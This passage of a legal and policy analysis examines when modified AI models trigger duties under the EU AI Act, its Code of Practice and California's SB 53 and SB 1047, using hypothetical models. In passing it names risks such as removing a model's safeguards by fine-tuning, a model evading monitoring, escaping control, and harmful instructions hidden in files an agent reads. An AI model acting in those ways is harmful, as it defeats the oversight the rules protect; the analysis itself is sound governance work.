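If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. Under Section 3.2.1 of the guidelines, the technical documentation need only cover what changed, and the copyright policy and the public summary of training content need only cover the data used in the modification. The European Commission bases this on Recital 109 of the Act, which gives the example of adding information about new training data to the existing documentation. A modifier from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

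A modifier who releases the result under a genuinely free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The summary requirement is among the first that the AI Office has enforced. Mondaq reports that in August 2026 the Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published one.

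The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, so the modifier must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. An open-source licence gives no exemption from these duties. The European Commission's FAQ could mislead modifiers about them, because it says in general terms that the obligations for significant modifications are limited to documenting the modification. The guidelines contain no such limit for models with systemic risk, and it would be difficult to apply one, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a modified Elm can help with a cyberattack has to test the whole model.

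The modifier must also notify the Commission under the same two-week rule as any other provider. It must state the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how it arrived at the estimate. It can contest the classification in the same way as Birch's provider.

The guidelines do not directly address an outsider whose modification takes an ordinary model over 10^25 FLOP. Birch took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An outsider who adds 3 × 10^24 has used 37.5% of the original compute and becomes a provider. Under the annex, a model's total includes the compute used to train any existing parameters it starts from, so the modified Birch reaches 1.1 × 10^25. The outsider therefore appears to have systemic-risk duties, although Section 3.2.2 mentions only modifications of models that already had systemic risk.

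If the outsider adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, still above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. But the addition is only 31% of Birch's original training compute, so the outsider is not a provider under the one-third criterion. Birch's original provider has not modified the model, so apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. The Commission could treat a modification that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP as a significant change in itself, but it has not said so.

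### Why one third

The European Commission gives several reasons for placing duties on modifiers who exceed the one-third compute threshold. Regulators, and companies that build on the modified model, may need to know how its properties have changed. A modification on this scale has probably used a lot of data, which makes the copyright policy and the training summary relevant. For models with systemic risk, the Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier has to assess it.

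These are good reasons for having a threshold, and the relationship between data and compute is a good reason for making it relative. None of them shows that the threshold should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The Commission expects a significant change at this level, but it offers no measurements of how models changed after modifications of different sizes. It also says few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking.

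A relative threshold is harder to justify for systemic risk than for documentation. It lets an outsider add 7 × 10^25 FLOP to Alder without taking on any duties, although that is seven times the compute at which the Act presumes an entire model poses systemic risk. Treating large and small models alike makes sense for documenting new training data, but the most capable models arguably need a lower threshold if the aim is to prevent large-scale harm.

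If only large modifications are unforeseeable, as the Commission's last reason implies, the original provider must be able to foresee those below the threshold and allow for them in its own assessment. This is convincing for the removal of a model's refusals. Developers know that fine-tuning can do this, so a provider that publishes its parameters can assume that someone will do it and judge the risk accordingly. It is less convincing when a specialist uses private data and unusual methods to give the model a skill that its developer never tested.

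### Cheap changes, short runs and long chains

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI examined this kind of threshold in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a few months before the Commission published its guidelines. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, including by adding scaffolding. They think a criterion for deciding whom to regulate should track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people.

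Compute is easy to measure, and a compute threshold tends to pick out companies with the resources to comply. It also exempts a very large number of people who modify models. Williams and colleagues mention that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A rule that covered most of them would be impossible to enforce and would burden thousands of harmless projects.

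Compute is a poor guide to risk, however. A developer can remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, and techniques that greatly improve performance often use less than 1% of the original training compute. Such changes fall far below one third, so as long as the Commission keeps to the one-third criterion, it has no direct power over the person who made them. It can require the original provider to assess its model better, but if the parameters are already public, neither the provider nor the Commission can retrieve the modified copies.

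Williams and colleagues also warn that a developer could stop training just below the line or structure its runs to use less compute. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the text of the law but defeats its intent and makes economic sense for the company. The study concerns the AI Act in general, but a company that ends a run at 32% to avoid the duties would fit the description. The company would gain little by doing this with an ordinary model, since the duties cover only the modification. If the model has systemic risk, the incentive is much greater because the company would avoid evaluations, incident reporting and supervision by the AI Office.

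The error margin and the lack of any rule on repeated modifications make such behaviour hard to detect. If a company adds 20% in January and another 20% in June, the guidelines do not specify whether this is one modification of 40% or two of 20%. Adding them together is sensible, at least when the company planned them together.

The right outcome is less clear when different companies modify the same model in turn. Suppose three unrelated companies each add 30% to the compute of the version they received. The compute behind the model grows by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, but if the "original model" is the version each company started from, none of the three becomes a provider. The first developer can hardly have foreseen the result, and that is the situation in which the Commission says a modifier should take over the duties.

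### Other triggers

Williams and colleagues compare compute with other criteria. A limit on the amount of fine-tuning data would have the same weaknesses as one on compute, because fine-tuning on a small dataset can remove safeguards. A rule aimed at dangerous data, such as material on chemical or biological weapons, would match some risks more closely, but regulators would struggle to separate dangerous biological data from ordinary biology. A rule based on who controls the parameters would apply to the people best able to reduce the risk, though some would see it as penalising open models.

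The most direct alternative is a capability trigger, under which a modifier takes on duties if the modified model can do new things or scores markedly better on standard tests. Williams and colleagues consider this a good proxy for some risks. Its drawback is that somebody has to test the modified model. A company can calculate its planned compute and notify the European Commission before training starts, but it may not know the model's new capabilities until it has paid for the training. The test methods are also unsettled. The Commission says that the field of external evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent.

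Williams and colleagues sketch a combination of criteria that would apply only to modifications of models already subject to regulation. A developer would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to such a model's safeguards, however little compute it used, or if it had other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk. Regulators could list signs of such a risk, such as a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of compute. For compute, they suggest starting at perhaps 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation, or 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

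Anyone who met these conditions would have to register with the authority and show either that the modification does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that they have taken measures to deal with that risk. They could do the former by showing that the original developer's safety argument still holds, which requires much less work than a full assessment.

In the earlier examples, the proposal would exempt the hospital group, assuming that only models with systemic risk are regulated. It would cover the company that removed Alder's refusals with 10^20 FLOP, which the one-third criterion misses. The software company that added 5 × 10^24 FLOP to Elm would have to look into the risk whether or not it knew Elm's training compute, because the threshold is fixed. The proposal seems to match duties to danger better than the Commission's test does.

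The proposal gives up some certainty in return, because developers would have to judge for themselves whether they had reason to expect an unacceptable risk, and careless ones might not consider the question. A criminal who strips safeguards from an open model is also unlikely to register. Williams and colleagues concede that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, and they recommend that governments collect evidence before regulating downstream developers. Until then, they would rely on voluntary guidance and on rules requiring the original developers to account for modifications.

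They also point to aviation, where the rules depend on the effect of a change, not on how much the modifier spent relative to the manufacturer. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft, for example by fitting new wing tips, needs a supplemental certificate showing that the whole aircraft remains safe with the new part. Minor changes, which do not appreciably affect properties such as weight, balance or structural strength, get lighter treatment, and a very extensive redesign may require a new certificate. But aviation regulators have an approved design to compare with and established ways of measuring the difference, while a company that modifies a language model may not have seen the original developer's tests or full results.

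The European Commission has left room to change its approach to modifiers as technology and the market evolve. Separately, it says that it may in future consider benchmarks when assessing whether a model is general-purpose, and that it is looking for measures of generality and capability that smaller companies can apply fairly easily.

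## Providers under the EU Code: when a Model Report must be updated

Alder's developer remains Alder's provider however much training it adds, so the one-third test does not apply to it. If it has signed the Code of Practice, its Model Report explains to the AI Office why Alder's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the Safety and Security chapter requires it to update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined".

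Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to carry out a new, full risk assessment whenever Measure 7.6 requires it to update its Model Report.

Measure 7.6 contains no compute threshold. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) helps explain why. It undertakes to make measures hard for companies to circumvent, partly by avoiding unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics". Training compute is such a proxy. On timing, the draft committed signatories only to assessing systemic risk at "appropriate points" in the lifecycle and left the detail to separate measures.

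### The conditions stated at release

Under Measure 7.2, before a signatory places a model on the market, its Model Report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins used. The report must also describe how the signatory decided to go ahead and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Suppose Alder's developer has set a risk tier for cyber offence at 20%, meaning that a model that solves 20% of a set of difficult hacking exercises needs much stronger safeguards. To leave a margin, the developer treats any score above 12% as too high. Alder scores 5% when tested as a chat assistant, and the developer monitors accounts for misuse. The Model Report could then list conditions such as a score above 12%, access to a command line where Alder can run its own programs, or a widely shared technique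 for getting past the monitoring.

If one of these conditions occurs, the developer has a ground for updating the report. Signatories therefore write part of the trigger themselves, and it works better the more precisely they write it. Anyone can check whether a score has passed 12%, but people could easily disagree about a condition such as "if Alder becomes considerably more capable". The Code does not specify how precise the conditions must be, and a company may prefer vague ones because they commit it to less. It gains little by leaving out an obvious condition, however, because the other grounds in Measure 7.6 apply whether or not the company listed them.

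The European Commission's Code also requires the Model Report to describe, at a high level, the techniques the signatory intends to use to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. The AI Office can compare later changes with that description.

A signatory can assess some changes before they happen. Its Model Report covers versions it is going to release as well as those already on the market. It must evaluate the model under the conditions in which it expects people to use it, with equivalent tools and scaffolding, including integrations that are only "planned or considered". If Alder's developer was already working on the command line when it released the chat assistant, it should have tested Alder with a command line. If the original justification also held for that version, launching the command line later does not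 undermine the justification.

### Lighter tests during the lifecycle

Each signatory must describe and justify the trigger points for its lighter evaluations in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk across its models. It must have approved the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Alder's developer might run its automated hacking exercises after every 5 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, before adding each new tool, and whenever it doubles the compute Alder may use per request.

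These evaluations do not have to meet the standards for a full assessment, which include qualified teams, adequate time and a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do. An automated overnight run may be enough, which makes frequent testing practical. If Alder does well in a quick test, it has the ability, but a poor result may only mean that the test did not try hard enough to draw the ability out. A light test is therefore better at showing that a full assessment is needed than at ruling one out.

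Signatories must also monitor the model on the market. One stated purpose is to help them decide whether the Model Report needs an update. The Code's examples include collecting feedback from users, paying people who report flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. If Alder's developer sells a product that contains Alder, it must monitor Alder there too. As part of this monitoring, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless Alder counts as similarly safe to a model it has already assessed.

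The last input is information about serious incidents. Depending on the findings from the tests, monitoring and incidents, the signatory either makes its assessment broader or deeper, or carries out a full one. The Code thus allows an intermediate step between a quick test and a full assessment.

### The five example grounds

Measure 7.6 gives five examples of reasonable grounds for believing that the justification no longer holds:

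1. One of the conditions that the signatory listed in the Model Report has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so. The Code's own examples are further post-training, access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute.
3. People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into materially different AI systems, or will do so.
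4. A serious incident or a near miss has occurred, involving either this model or a similar one.
5. Something suggests that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate, such as evidence that the tests were a poor guide to behaviour outside the laboratory, or a marked improvement in testing methods.

The ground on capabilities, propensities and affordances matters most for a developer planning an update. It lists all three changes to Alder: the reinforcement learning, the command line and the larger compute allowance.

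For a signatory, Alder with a command line is a new version of Alder. Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, including versions "with access to different tools". The Code also lists access to tools and to computational power among a model's affordances. The developer therefore also cannot argue that a command line changes only the system around Alder, although that argument would work under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose.

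Because of the words "or will do so", a developer may have to decide on an update before the model changes. If it has scheduled a large reinforcement learning run and expects the run to make Alder much better at finding software flaws, it has grounds for an update before the run finishes.

Other grounds can apply even when Alder has not changed. Researchers might publish a scaffold that doubles the scores of comparable models on hacking exercises, which would suggest that the developer underestimated Alder's abilities too. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, can also be a ground when it involves another company's model, provided that model is similar. Under the glossary, a model is similar if the signatory assumes, based on the information it has, that the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are materially similar to those of its own.

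### Does every material change count?

Suppose further training makes Alder much better at translating legal documents but leaves its results in hacking and biology unchanged. Its capabilities have materially changed in the ordinary sense of "materially", but the reasons for thinking it safe have not. Does its developer need a new risk assessment?

On a broad reading of Measure 7.6, a change in capabilities that matches the listed example is enough to require an update. The list begins with "Examples of such grounds are", so anything that matches an example is a ground, without a separate inquiry into whether the justification has been weakened. The signatory also needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it has, not proof. The drafters included a link to the accuracy of the earlier assessment in the example about testing methods, but not in the one about capabilities.

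There is also a practical argument for the broad reading. Nobody can be sure a capability gain is harmless before testing for harm, and a company eager to launch is not the best judge of whether it can skip the tests. Signatories also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

On a narrow reading, a change counts only if it gives reason to doubt the justification. The opening sentence of Measure 7.6 supports this, because it contains the rule and the list only illustrates it. On a broader reading, the example about incidents would have the strange result that any near miss at one company would oblige every signatory with a similar model to repeat its full assessment, even if the cause was a fault that only the first company's product had. Measure 1.3, which covers reviews of the Framework, limits the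 equivalent example to incidents that are likely to indicate unacceptable risk. It seems more likely that the drafters left this limit out of Measure 7.6 because they thought the opening sentence already supplied it than because they meant it not to apply.

The broad reading also creates a problem for safety fixes. If Alder's developer trains Alder to refuse a dangerous type of request that it used to answer, Alder's propensities have materially changed. Under the broad reading, the developer would have to finish a full assessment before releasing the fix, and users would have the more dangerous version in the meantime. The narrow reading avoids this, provided the fix has no worrying side effects.

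The rest of the chapter mostly supports the same conclusion. Measure 1.2 allows a signatory to deepen its assessment without doing a full one, which would be of little use if every material change required a full assessment. In the recitals, signatories recognise that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and that they should interpret all measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, to which better legal translation has no obvious relevance.

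The glossary does not define "materially". The two readings give different answers if any substantial change is material, but the same answer if only changes that matter to systemic risk are, because the improvement in translation would then not be material.

The two readings also agree in many important cases. Alder's report relies partly on a low score for hacking. Training that raises the score from 5% to 14% takes it past the developer's own limit of 12%, so the justification fails on either reading, although the score is still below the 20% tier. The narrow reading also isn't always lenient towards models that already have dangerous abilities, because their developers rely on safeguards and a stronger model may do more damage when those safeguards fail.

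On balance, the narrow reading fits the Code's text and purpose better, but if a capability relevant to an identified systemic risk changes materially, the developer should treat this as a ground for an update unless it already has evidence that the justification still holds. This might be earlier tests with the same tools, or a safety margin that the new results leave intact. The developer should write down its reasoning, since signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request.

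Small changes can also add up. If four updates raise Alder's score to 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%, each increase is small. But the developer has to check whether the justification in its report still holds, and that justification was based on a score of 5% and a limit of 12%. It therefore has to compare the current Alder with the version in the report, not with last month's version.

The AI Office could settle the matter through guidance or a revision of the Code. Signatories accept that the chapter must be read together with the Office's guidance, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says the Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code. The Office will also review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. Any change to the text would bind only the companies that sign the new version.

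### Deliberate changes and earlier work

The deadline depends on whether the signatory made the change itself. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must complete both the updated report and the full assessment behind it before it makes the change available on the market. For everything else, such as an incident or a new testing method, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the reason for the update. The Code gives no number of days. This division is sensible because a company can postpone its own launch but can't control when a researcher publishes a new scaffold.

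The rule that the report must be finished first applies to changes that reach the market. If the developer lets only its own staff use the new Alder, it may complete the report later, but the Code still applies. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

A full assessment can reuse some earlier work. For Alder's command line, the developer could probably keep its literature reviews, most of its work on biological weapons, and its assessment of how well it protects the parameters against theft. It could not keep the hacking results, because they came from a model that could only describe an attack. It would also have to reassess loss of control, since Alder can now act on a computer, and test whether its filters catch harmful instructions in the files and web pages Alder reads.

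Any part of the assessment that a provider repeats must meet the full standard. The European Commission's Code mentions at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Independent external evaluators must also take part, unless the model counts as similarly safe or the provider searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. A provider that could not find one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

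A change that affects even one systemic risk will therefore usually take at least a month to assess. Companies that update their models every few weeks can hardly assess every update this way, so they have a strong reason to test widely at the start and keep most later updates within what they have already assessed.

### The six-monthly update

Even if nothing has undermined the justification, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each model that is among its own most capable on the market. A small company's best model therefore falls under the rule even if a larger competitor sells a much stronger one. These updates also require a full assessment, which may again reuse earlier work.

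Signatories do not need to provide the six-monthly update in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the AI Office last received the report or an update.
- The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- For each identified systemic risk, the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the Code's label for a model that adds no material risk over one already assessed.

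The exception for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially", so, taken literally, even a modest improvement or one new tool is enough to lose it. A developer that updates its flagship model every month will therefore almost never qualify.

The six-monthly reports help limit the damage if a company is too lenient with itself about what is material. On the narrow reading, Alder's improvement in translation requires no immediate update, but it would still go into the next report. The reports do not cover older and smaller models that are no longer among the company's best. For those models, the timing of a new assessment depends almost entirely on the company's judgement of what undermines the justification.

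A fixed interval can take safety staff away from testing new models to write about old ones whose risks have barely changed. The exceptions remove the clearest cases of waste but not all of them, since any change to a model rules out the exception for unchanged models. The burden also depends on how many companies the rule covers. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to adapt the threshold. If it does not, companies some way behind the frontier could have to update their reports every six months under a rule the drafters did not design for them. Many could perhaps rely on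 the exception for similarly safe models, but they would first have to show that it applies.

### Notifying the AI Office

A signatory must give the AI Office access to a new Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. For an update, Measure 7.7 allows five business days after the update is "confirmed", meaning that it has the approvals required by the company's governance procedures. Companies send these documents through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

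The signatory may delay the full document by up to 15 further business days to facilitate placing a model on the market, if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, the account of the decision to proceed, and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique that makes models much more capable.

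The extra time applies only to submitting the report, and the signatory must still finish the assessment before releasing a deliberate change. But the AI Office may well see the results only after the change is on the market, up to a week later in the normal case and about four weeks later with the extra time. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve updates in advance. The signatory decides whether to proceed, and the Office can question the decision afterwards.

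The public may learn less, because Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### A command line three months after release

The timeline below follows Alder through one change, in which it gains only the command line and has no further training. Alder is the developer's most capable model, and the developer has signed the Code. The developer had not planned or considered the tool when it released the chat assistant. The calculation does not account for public holidays.

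| Date | What the developer does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2027 | Last day to approve the Framework, including the trigger points for lighter tests | 1.1 |
| 1 June 2027 | Releases Alder as a chat assistant; the AI Office has access to the Model Report, which gives a hacking score of 5% and a limit of 12% | 7.2, 7.7 |
| 5 July 2027 | Decides to add a command line | 7.6 |
| 12 July 2027 | Runs the automated exercises with the command line; Alder scores 13% | 1.2 |
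| 19 July to 13 August 2027 | Evaluates Alder fully over 20 business days, with an external evaluator; Alder scores 16% | 1.2, 3.2 |
| 16 to 27 August 2027 | Adds monitoring that stops suspicious commands, then repeats the risk assessment; Alder scores 7% with the monitoring | 4.2 |
| 30 August 2027 | Approves the updated Model Report | 7.6 |
| 1 September 2027 | Launches the command line | 7.6 |
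| 6 September 2027 | Last day to give the AI Office the updated report | 7.7 |
| 27 September 2027 | Last day if the developer uses the full delay and has supplied an interim report | 7.7 |
| 6 March 2028 | Next six-monthly update, if the AI Office received the last one on 6 September | 7.6 |

On 5 July, the developer arguably has a ground for updating the report, because it knows that Alder's affordances will change. It clearly has one after the test on 12 July, because the score of 13% is above the limit in its own report. It therefore could not launch the command line in mid-July on either reading of Measure 7.6.

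The second round of assessment takes only ten business days. The developer could defend this because the Code links the time for an evaluation to the novelty of the method, and in August the developer is repeating tests it has already built. Ten days may still be too short for an evaluator to find out whether Alder can evade the monitoring.

If Alder had scored 6% on 12 July, the two readings would give different schedules. On the broad reading, a command line is a material change in affordances whatever the score, so the developer would still have to wait until about September to launch. On the narrow reading, the developer could launch in mid-July if it had good reason to trust the quick test. It would then have to send the AI Office an updated report by 1 December, six months after the first, because Alder's affordances had changed. Customers would have used the new version for four and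 a half months before the developer had to assess it in full. A model outside the company's top range would have no December deadline.

The outcome also changes if the developer adds nothing but customers connect Alder to command lines through its API. The developer made no deliberate change, so it does not have to finish the assessment before release. Once it learns that Alder is running commands on many customers' computers, it has a reasonable time to update the report. However, it may have to explain why it did not foresee this. Signatories must test a model under conditions that match the known uses of similar models, unless they can rule out those uses for their own.

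### Companies that have not signed

Measure 7.6 binds only signatories, and a late update is not in itself a violation of the AI Act. Lateness still matters because the Commission focuses its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code, and a company that misses an update loses its simplest evidence of compliance. In a Q&A last updated in July 2026, the Commission promised that, until August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

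In Section 5.1 of its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects a developer that has not signed the Code to report its own measures to the AI Office, and suggests justifying them with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. For systemic risk, the same applies to a company that has signed the Code but opted out of its Safety and Security chapter.

If Alder's developer had not signed the Code, it would not have to ask whether the command line "materially undermined" anything, and it could use its own trigger, such as a fixed list of changes that always require a new assessment. But a gap analysis would compare that trigger with Measure 7.6. If the developer reassessed Alder after further training but not after adding tools, it would have to explain why that is adequate when the Code specifically mentions tools. It would also need records of what it tested before launching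 the command line, and when.

The AI Office may send a company that has not signed the Code more requests for information and for access to evaluate its models, because it knows less about how the company complies. The Office also expects every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether or not it has signed. If the Commission fines a provider, it may count commitments implemented in line with the Code as a mitigating factor. A company that has not signed may find it harder to claim that benefit, even if it reassesses its models just as often.

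## California: who decides that a model is substantially modified

In California, the developer also has to decide whether Alder with a command line is "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" under Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). If it is, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" the command line's launch. No agency has to approve the report or receive a copy.

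The statute does not define "substantially modified" or set a test for how much a model must change, though it defines twelve other terms, including "deploy" and "model weight". Large frontier developers must supply their own test. Each must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

### What the words could mean

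If a dispute reached a court, the judge would have to interpret the phrase, and the rest of the statute gives mixed guidance. The rule for counting training compute groups fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with "other material modifications", so further training is a kind of modification. Alder's reinforcement learning on programming tasks clearly qualifies. But this rule only concerns counting compute, so it doesn't settle how much training is substantial. It also suggests that a modification uses training compute, and giving a model a command line uses none.

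SB 53's definition of an AI model supports a broader reading. The law defines a model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a weight as a parameter *in* a model. A model could therefore include more than its parameters, and adding a command line could modify it. Sun and colleagues would treat the command line as part of the system around Alder, but California's definition does not separate a model from the system around it.

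The required contents of the report are probably the best guide to whether a modification is substantial. If an update makes the last report wrong or seriously incomplete, for instance about the model's intended uses or catastrophic risks, there is good reason to require a new one. The legislature directed courts to construe the act liberally, and in its findings it described the aim as giving the government and the public "timely and accurate information".

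On this view, giving Alder a command line substantially modifies it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chat assistant that can only describe a cyberattack hardly raises this risk, because a person has to carry out the attack, but a model that can run programs itself does. Improving Alder's legal translation, by contrast, would leave everything in the last report accurate.

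California law already used a similar phrase before SB 53. According to SB 53's official digest, developers of generative AI had to document their training data when they released a system or a "substantial modification" to one. That law covers systems and services and requires a different kind of disclosure, so it is weak evidence of what the phrase means for a frontier model.

### Publishing without a duty to assess

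SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish information, but it does not directly require anyone to assess a modified model. Large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must disclose more than others.

| | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | Website, a way to contact the company, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
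| Published framework | Not required | Required, with a review at least once a year |
| Risk from internal use | No regular reports | Summaries of any assessments, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Ban on materially false or misleading statements | Covers catastrophic risk and how the company manages it | Also covers compliance with the framework |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

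A large developer must summarise the assessments it conducted "pursuant to" its own framework. If Alder's framework requires a fresh assessment only after a long training run, Alder could publish a report about the command line that refers back to the assessment of the chat assistant. It could include the report in a system card, the longer document that many developers publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

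The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model or use one extensively internally. The updated Alder is still a frontier model, so the developer needs a way to decide whether its old assessment is good enough for the new version. But SB 53 sets no standard for that decision.

An earlier version of the bill linked publishing more closely to testing. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, summarises a provision requiring developers to explain when a model was "substantially modified enough to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". The final text mentions only disclosures. The committee's second analysis, in September, listed simplified disclosure requirements among the amendments that addressed opponents'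 concerns, which may explain the change.

In California, everyone can read the report on launch day, but it may not be based on any new testing. Testing comes before the launch under the EU Code, though the public may see little of it.

SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. The rule does not use the phrase "substantially modified", and because the schedule is fixed, no one has to decide how much a model has changed. If only the developer's staff use the retrained Alder, no transparency report is due, but any assessment of the risks would have to appear in the next summary. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The July version of the bill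 would have required developers to publish the assessments themselves on their websites.

### How a company's own definition binds it

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with it is a violation in itself. Suppose Alder's framework promises a new transparency report whenever the model's score on the hacking exercises doubles. If further training raises the score from 5% to 14% and the developer releases the new version without a report, it has broken its framework, however a court interprets "substantially modified". To prove this, California's Attorney General would need little more than the framework and the two scores.

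The case is harder if the framework promises a new report only when the developer gives a model a new name. The developer could then release the stronger Alder under the old name and still keep its promise. It could argue that SB 53 lets developers decide when a model is substantially modified, and that the legislature could have written a fixed test if it had wanted one.

The Attorney General could reply that smaller frontier developers must also publish a report on substantially modified models, although they need not have a framework. "Substantially modified" must therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on a company's own definition, and that meaning should apply to large developers too. This seems the better argument. A court would probably give weight to a reasonable criterion that a company had published in advance, but it would not have to accept one that exempts almost every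 update.

The civil penalty for either violation depends on the severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The maximum is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The statute does not specify whether a missing report that also breaches the framework counts as one violation or two. SB 53's penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish a report faces no civil penalty under it.

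A company can also change its criterion. If it materially modifies its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Alder's developer might raise the threshold from a doubled score to a tripled one on 1 March, release the stronger model on 2 March and publish the amended framework on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the old version still bound the company on 2 March because it was the only one the public could see. SB 53 doesn't clearly settle this, so a cautious developer would publish the amendment before releasing the model.

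The ban on false statements could apply even if no new report is due. If Alder's developer tells customers after the update that the model still poses little cyber risk, although its own tests show otherwise, it may have made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It could avoid liability only if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. It is less clear whether the developer could be liable for leaving an outdated system card online, because the card was accurate when it was published.

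The Attorney General may have trouble finding out about such cases because companies' test scores are usually private. One possible source is the staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are likely to know whether anyone retested a model before an update. SB 53 protects these staff if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

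Only the legislature or the courts can clarify what "substantially modified" means, because no agency can define it by regulation. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules that let companies meet California's incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal requirements. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations must cover three definitions, but this term isn't one of them.

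### The numerical rule in SB 1047

A year earlier, California's legislature had passed a more precise rule in a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill would have applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation.

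Alder's first round of reinforcement learning, at 2 × 10^25 operations, would have fallen below the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25, and a round of 8 × 10^25 would have exceeded it. The cost condition would rarely have changed the result. At the H100 speed that the Commission assumes, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million processor hours, which would cost less than $10 million only at a price below about $0.60 an hour.

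SB 1047 also defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol detailing how its tests assessed the risks of such modifications. It would therefore have had to consider command-line access in its testing, although adding that access uses no training compute. It would also have had to re-evaluate its procedures, its safeguards and the model's capabilities every year.

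SB 1047 was also hard to apply, despite its numerical thresholds. If someone fine-tuned a copy of a covered model with less compute, the copy counted as a "derivative", for which the original developer had some responsibility, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $1,000, unless they had also combined it with other software. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the bill mentioned removing safeguards as a type of modification.
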